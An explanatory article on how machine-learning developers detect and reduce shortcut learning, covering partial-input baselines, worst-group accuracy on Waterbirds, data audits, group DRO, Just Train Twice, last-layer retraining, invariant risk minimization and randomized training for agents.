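OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit only after a later model had picked it up. To find a shortcut earlier, developers usually have to remove, edit or record the suspected cue. The methods differ in how much people must know about the cue beforehand.

### Leaving out part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each example. If nobody could do the task without the missing part, a baseline that scores above chance must be using cues in the part it receives.

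In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) applied this test to a dataset of short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two assumptions, called warrants. The reason supports the claim under the right warrant and the opposite claim under the wrong one. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The warrants differ on whether other search engines redirect to Google. BERT, a language model from 2018, got 77% of the test items right in its best run, close to the 80% average for untrained people.

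When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still reached 71%. The strongest cue they found was the word "not". In 64% of all items, only one warrant contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Picking the warrant with "not" and guessing on the other items would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%

On the test items alone, the same rule would score only about 52%, so BERT must have used other cues too.

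A high score from the warrants alone shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model that sees the whole argument might not rely on it. Niven and Kao therefore added a copy of each test item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Any rule that ignores the claim gets exactly one item in each pair right and scores 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, scored at most 53%.

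This method requires people to know which parts of the input the task needs, but they don't have to suspect a particular cue. *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) had already reported that a different model's accuracy on the same dataset fell only from 64.43% to 60.60% without the claim, a sign that it might be using a shortcut. Robots failed the same kind of test by completing their tasks without instructions. However, a partial-input baseline misses cues that depend on a combination of parts. When Niven and Kao added negated claims to the training data, models scored above chance by using word patterns that linked claims to warrants.

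### Accuracy by group

A second approach is to split the test set by the suspected cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

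Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on each group.

| Group | Approximate share of training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 72.6% |
| Average, weighted by share | 100% | 97.3% |

The network's average accuracy is high, but it misclassifies more than a quarter of the birds on mismatched backgrounds. Even if it misclassified all of them, its average accuracy would still be almost 94%. Researchers therefore report the worst-group accuracy, which is 72.6% here.

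When the background changes, accuracy falls by 26 points for landbirds and 24 for waterbirds, so the rarity of a class is not the main problem. But to measure this, someone must first suspect that the background matters and record it for every test image. The number of groups also grows quickly, since five yes-or-no attributes and two classes already make 64.

### Editing the cue

Instead of comparing different images, researchers can change the cue in one image and see whether the answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned such counterfactual edits into a score. In one of their tasks, a network estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and they had added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty. For a cue c that accompanies class j, the score is

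P[f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j]

If the network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to older age groups, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to the youngest group, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its score was below 0.1.

Changing a cue gives direct evidence of whether a model relies on it, but only if the cue is known and nothing else changes. A tag is easy to add, but the dispute over the cue-conflict images showed that texture is much harder to isolate.

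### Attribution maps and their false alarms

Attribution maps, such as the saliency maps of the Pong agents, seem to avoid this requirement, because a person might notice a highlighted cue that nobody had suspected. Adebayo and colleagues tested this idea on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and used the score above to confirm which networks relied on the cue.

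They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table shows the results for tagged images of dogs.

| Attribution method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

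The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. With the simplest method, they resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The maps also didn't reliably reveal the blurred background. And no map can highlight a tag in an image that doesn't contain one, so a user who doesn't know about the tag may never look at the images that do.

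Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people warier but did not lead them to reject it. Telling people about possible cues helped only with a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names, where the median fell to 2.

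*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare methods of different types. Even an accurate map can mislead people, as the Pong maps did. Maps are more useful for suggesting which cue to edit than for showing that a network uses no shortcut.

### Auditing the data before training

A cue can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can extract it from the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration call these properties utility and detectability in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). Their tool, G-AUDIT, measures both before anyone trains the model.

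Utility is the mutual information between an attribute and the label. On Waterbirds, the label has an entropy of about 0.78 bits, and knowing the background reduces that by about 0.54 bits. To measure detectability, the tool trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the input and uses its predictions only on examples left out of its training. It then computes the mutual information between these predictions and the attribute's true values. If the label itself affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, the tool trains a separate predictor for each label. Otherwise, a predictor could infer the attribute from signs of the disease.

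Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 skin images for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones. Both measures in the table are adjusted for chance, so they are not in bits.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
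| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height and width are those of the original files. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the network must have recognized the original size from other traces. Size probably indicates which camera or clinic an image came from. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* illustrates how this could happen with two clinics that use different cameras, one of which specializes in cancer. The cancer clinic's pictures also often include a ruler for tracking a tumor's growth.

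To judge the risk from an attribute with a utility of only 0.05, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily visible artificial mark to the images, gave it the same utility, and trained classifiers on them. When they reversed the link between mark and label, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. This estimates the worst case, since a real cue may be harder to detect and is unlikely to reverse completely.

Nobody has to suspect a particular attribute before running an audit, but the audit covers only recorded attributes. The skin collection's records do not list rulers, so the tool could flag the year or image size but not the ruler. Shortcuts and core features both have high utility and detectability, so the tool cannot tell them apart and an expert has to decide. An earlier version for medical images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly imperceptible artifacts that its developers had planted.

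### Reweighting and group DRO

Once the groups are known, the simplest remedy is to give the rare ones more weight in training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, so the 56 images of waterbirds on land get about 1% of the total weight. Reweighting gives each group the same total weight, so each of those 56 images counts about 60 times as much as an image of a landbird on land.

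Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y) | group g]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. This has the same form as the minimax-regret training of the maze agents, with groups instead of levels and loss instead of regret.

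Sagawa and colleagues solve it with a set of group weights q_g that change during training. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an example from a group g and computes the loss ℓ.
2. It multiplies q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by q_g.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each. Three have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1.1. With η = 1, one update of all four raises the high-loss group's weight to 0.48 and lowers each of the others to 0.17. As that group's loss falls, its weight stops growing.

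Sagawa and colleagues ran their comparison on Waterbirds, CelebA (the celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare), and MultiNLI (a language task in which words such as "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
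| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting alone accounts for most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, it slightly reduced performance on the worst group, apparently because it overemphasized a rare group at the expense of others.

These methods work poorly if the network memorizes the exceptions. With standard settings, networks fit nearly every training image, including those in the rarest groups. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the min-max formula, which minimizes the largest one, has little effect. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under these conditions. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorization and raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%. Ordinary training's fell to 37.8%, because it kept average accuracy high at the expense of the rare group.

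Small groups are also easier to memorize than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss before choosing the group with the highest loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the largest group. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

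The groups don't have to be exactly right. In another test on CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups. Lipstick is a close substitute for gender, though, so this result is weak evidence about cues nobody has thought of.

### Training twice

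Labeling the background of every training image is expensive. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, instead uses a network's mistakes to find the images that don't fit the shortcut. It first trains an ordinary network, stopping early because a network that had memorized every example would make no mistakes. It then collects the training examples that the network gets wrong and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times.

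On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up 19.1% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training images. When Liu and colleagues replaced each mistake with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by rebalancing the groups, not by finding especially instructive images.

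Liu and colleagues' method still needs some group labels. Developers must choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies when training the second. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels. They also tried choosing them by average accuracy, which requires no group labels.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
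|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation set | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned for average accuracy | Nowhere | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Without group labels for tuning, the gains disappeared. The scores of 62.5% and 40.6% are close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training with standard settings. Two other methods that Liu and colleagues tested had the same problem, and one of them fell to 44.1% on Waterbirds. Methods that train without group labels can thus depend heavily on them for tuning. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labeled validation images, but someone must know which cue to label.

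Much of the benefit may also come from simpler sources. Puli and colleagues got ordinary training to 72.8% on CelebA through tuning alone. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) notes that balancing the classes, which requires only the ordinary labels, can also improve worst-group accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, class balancing matched group DRO on a dataset of toxic comments. New methods should have to beat both tuning and class balancing.

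### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a score w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for image x. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept φ from ordinary training and fitted only a new w, using a small dataset in which every group was equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 92.9%, about as high as with group DRO.

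A new last layer can only reweight existing features, so the result implies that the original network computed features that distinguish the birds well but gave them too little weight relative to the background. On balanced data, the background no longer predicts the label, so refitting w removes most of its influence. Similarly, the maze-solving network represented the position of the cheese but often headed for the corner.

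However, networks may not always learn the core features. The Waterbirds network was first trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so it probably learned some of its bird features there. If a simpler cue has kept a network from learning the core feature at all, a new last layer cannot use that feature. The method also needs group labels for the balanced set, though far fewer than group DRO does.

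*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) also retrains the classification layer, using a part of the training data that was not used to train the feature layers. Separate data matters because features can encode memorized details of their training images, which makes the exceptions among those images look easier to classify than new ones. The reported results compare well with group DRO and Just Train Twice, including when only the validation set has group labels.

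### Invariant risk minimization

Another approach replaces group labels with data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The idea is that a core feature should have the same relation to the label everywhere, while a spurious one should not. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for features φ and a last layer w that solve

min_{φ,w} Σ_e L_e(w, φ), where w also minimizes L_e(w, φ) in each environment e

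L_e is the average loss in environment e. The condition requires the same last layer to be the best possible in every environment.

Requiring a feature's best weight to be the same in every training environment can exclude a feature that predicts the label well. In Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while digit shape agrees 75% of the time in both. For a feature with values +1 and −1 that agrees with the label with probability p, the weight with the lowest logistic loss is log(p/(1 − p)). For color, this weight is 2.20 in the first environment and 1.39 in the second. For shape, it is 1.10 in both. The requirement therefore excludes color, even though color is more accurate than shape.

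The same calculation shows when the method fails. If color agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, one weight would suit both, and the method would treat color as invariant. It would do the same with a shortcut that is equally reliable in all the training hospitals. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a model with many spurious features, the method can fail even in the linear case unless there are more environments than spurious features. In the nonlinear case, it can fail badly when the test data differ too much from the training data, which is when it is most needed.

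The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice developers penalize the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the last layer. Here too, a network can get around the method by memorizing the training examples. If its loss on every example is near zero, the gradient is also near zero, so it incurs almost no penalty whatever features it uses.

### Randomizing what an agent sees

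Developers of agents can often generate new training situations, which is rarely possible with photographs. In domain randomization, a simulator varies properties that should not matter, such as colors, lighting and camera angles, independently of the correct action. A randomized property can't predict the correct action, so relying on it doesn't increase the agent's reward. Placing the coin at random in CoinRun similarly removed the link between position and reward, and putting each Waterbirds bird on a random background would remove the link between scenery and label.

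Randomization removes links only for the features that designers think to vary, and it needs enough variety to work. Procgen is a collection of simple games whose levels a program generates with different layouts, colors and backgrounds. Agents usually train on 200 levels of a game, which is few enough that a background can happen to identify a level, and the agent can memorize what to do there.

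Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, try to make agents ignore information they don't need. An obvious way is to train a second network to hide irrelevant pixels, but an unfamiliar background can mislead this network just as it misleads the agent, because the network uses the whole picture to choose what to hide.

Their alternative works inside an attention network, which divides the picture into regions and lets each region draw information from the others. For each pair of regions, a learned rule decides whether one may use information from the other. In the first layer, the rule sees only those two regions, so scenery elsewhere can't affect its decision. Training also adds the penalty

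(α − active paths / possible paths)²

where a path is a route by which information from a region can reach the output. The researchers set α to 0.05, which pushes the network to keep about 5% of the paths. The table gives average returns on the training levels and on new ones.

| Game | Convolutional network | Attention | Attention with hidden pixels | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.90 → 2.19 | 5.33 → 3.85 | 6.81 → 4.86 | 13.24 → 10.95 |
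| Heist | 7.41 → 1.98 | 6.46 → 2.62 | 5.51 → 2.74 | 8.36 → 4.12 |
| Maze | 9.26 → 4.69 | 5.78 → 4.88 | 6.34 → 4.49 | 9.77 → 5.41 |
| CoinRun | 9.78 → 8.92 | 9.68 → 8.42 | 9.32 → 8.21 | 9.51 → 8.84 |

Sparse attention had the highest return on new levels in all ten games tested except CoinRun. Part of the improvement has little to do with shortcuts, because the agents also did better on the levels they had trained on. In Dodgeball, the return on training levels was more than double that of ordinary attention. In Maze, where an agent needs to see most of the picture, the drop in return from training levels to new ones was larger with sparse attention than without it (4.36 points against 0.90).

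The new levels also come from the same generator as the old ones, so this test would not expose a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin.

### Planting a cue in CartPole

In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, for a maximum return of 500. The agent needs only four inputs: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) added eight more inputs that revealed the best action during training but contained only noise in the test. They compared a standard PPO agent given all twelve inputs with one given only the original four.

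| Pole | All twelve inputs, cue works → noise | Four inputs, cue works → noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 → 15 | 500 → 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 → 23 | 487 → 487 |
| Three times as heavy | 490 → 14 | 346 → 347 |

The standard agents lost at least 95% of their return, although the four numbers they needed were still available and unchanged. The task had not become harder, so the drop clearly shows that the agents had relied on a shortcut.

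The experiment is much weaker evidence for the remedy. The agent without the cues never receives the extra inputs, so replacing them with noise can't affect it. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the cues "by construction", but they still credit their algorithm with removing nearly all of the drop. The difficulty is knowing which eight of the twelve inputs to withhold, and the experiment takes this as given. With the heavy pole, the agent without the cues also did considerably worse as long as the cues worked, so a developer who looked only at the training score could find the shortcut attractive.

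Changing the reward, as with the penalty for needless tool calls, can sometimes work without a list of cues, but it requires a way to recognize the unwanted behavior.

### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most of these remedies target a particular cue, but real data usually contains several. Suppose the Waterbirds photographs also had a watermark that was common on pictures of waterbirds. While the background predicts the label well, the model can receive little gradient for learning either the watermark or the bird's shape. Removing the background cue restores that gradient, which can increase the model's reliance on the watermark as much as on the shape.

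In the two-weight model, the spurious feature supplied 4.5 of an ordinary example's margin of 4.7 after one step. Without it, the margin would have been 0.2, and the example would have pushed on the weights about 50 times as hard. That push strengthens every remaining feature that predicts the label, so if the watermark is more available than the bird's shape, the network will learn the watermark first.

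A second cue can also become more influential without any further learning. For example, if a classifier gives the background a weight of 3 and the watermark a weight of 2, the background determines the output whenever the two point to different classes. If a developer sets the background's weight to zero, the watermark determines the output in all of those cases, though its weight hasn't changed.

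Reweighting can even strengthen a correlation that was barely there. Suppose 14 of the 56 waterbirds on land have a watermark, and 5% of the images in every other group do. In the original data, about 6% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have one, so it is nearly useless as a cue. After reweighting, waterbirds on land count for half of all waterbirds, and the share of waterbirds with a watermark rises to 15%, three times the share of landbirds. Worst-group accuracy might not reveal the new shortcut, because the groups are defined by background alone.

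Similar substitutions have occurred in practice. The Boxing agent that could no longer see color seems to have relied on starting positions instead, and the language model with a penalty on length became more confident. Developers can balance the data for both cues at once, but each additional cue doubles the number of groups. With background and watermark there would be eight groups, and an eighth of the total weight would fall on those 14 images of watermarked waterbirds, which a large network can easily memorize.
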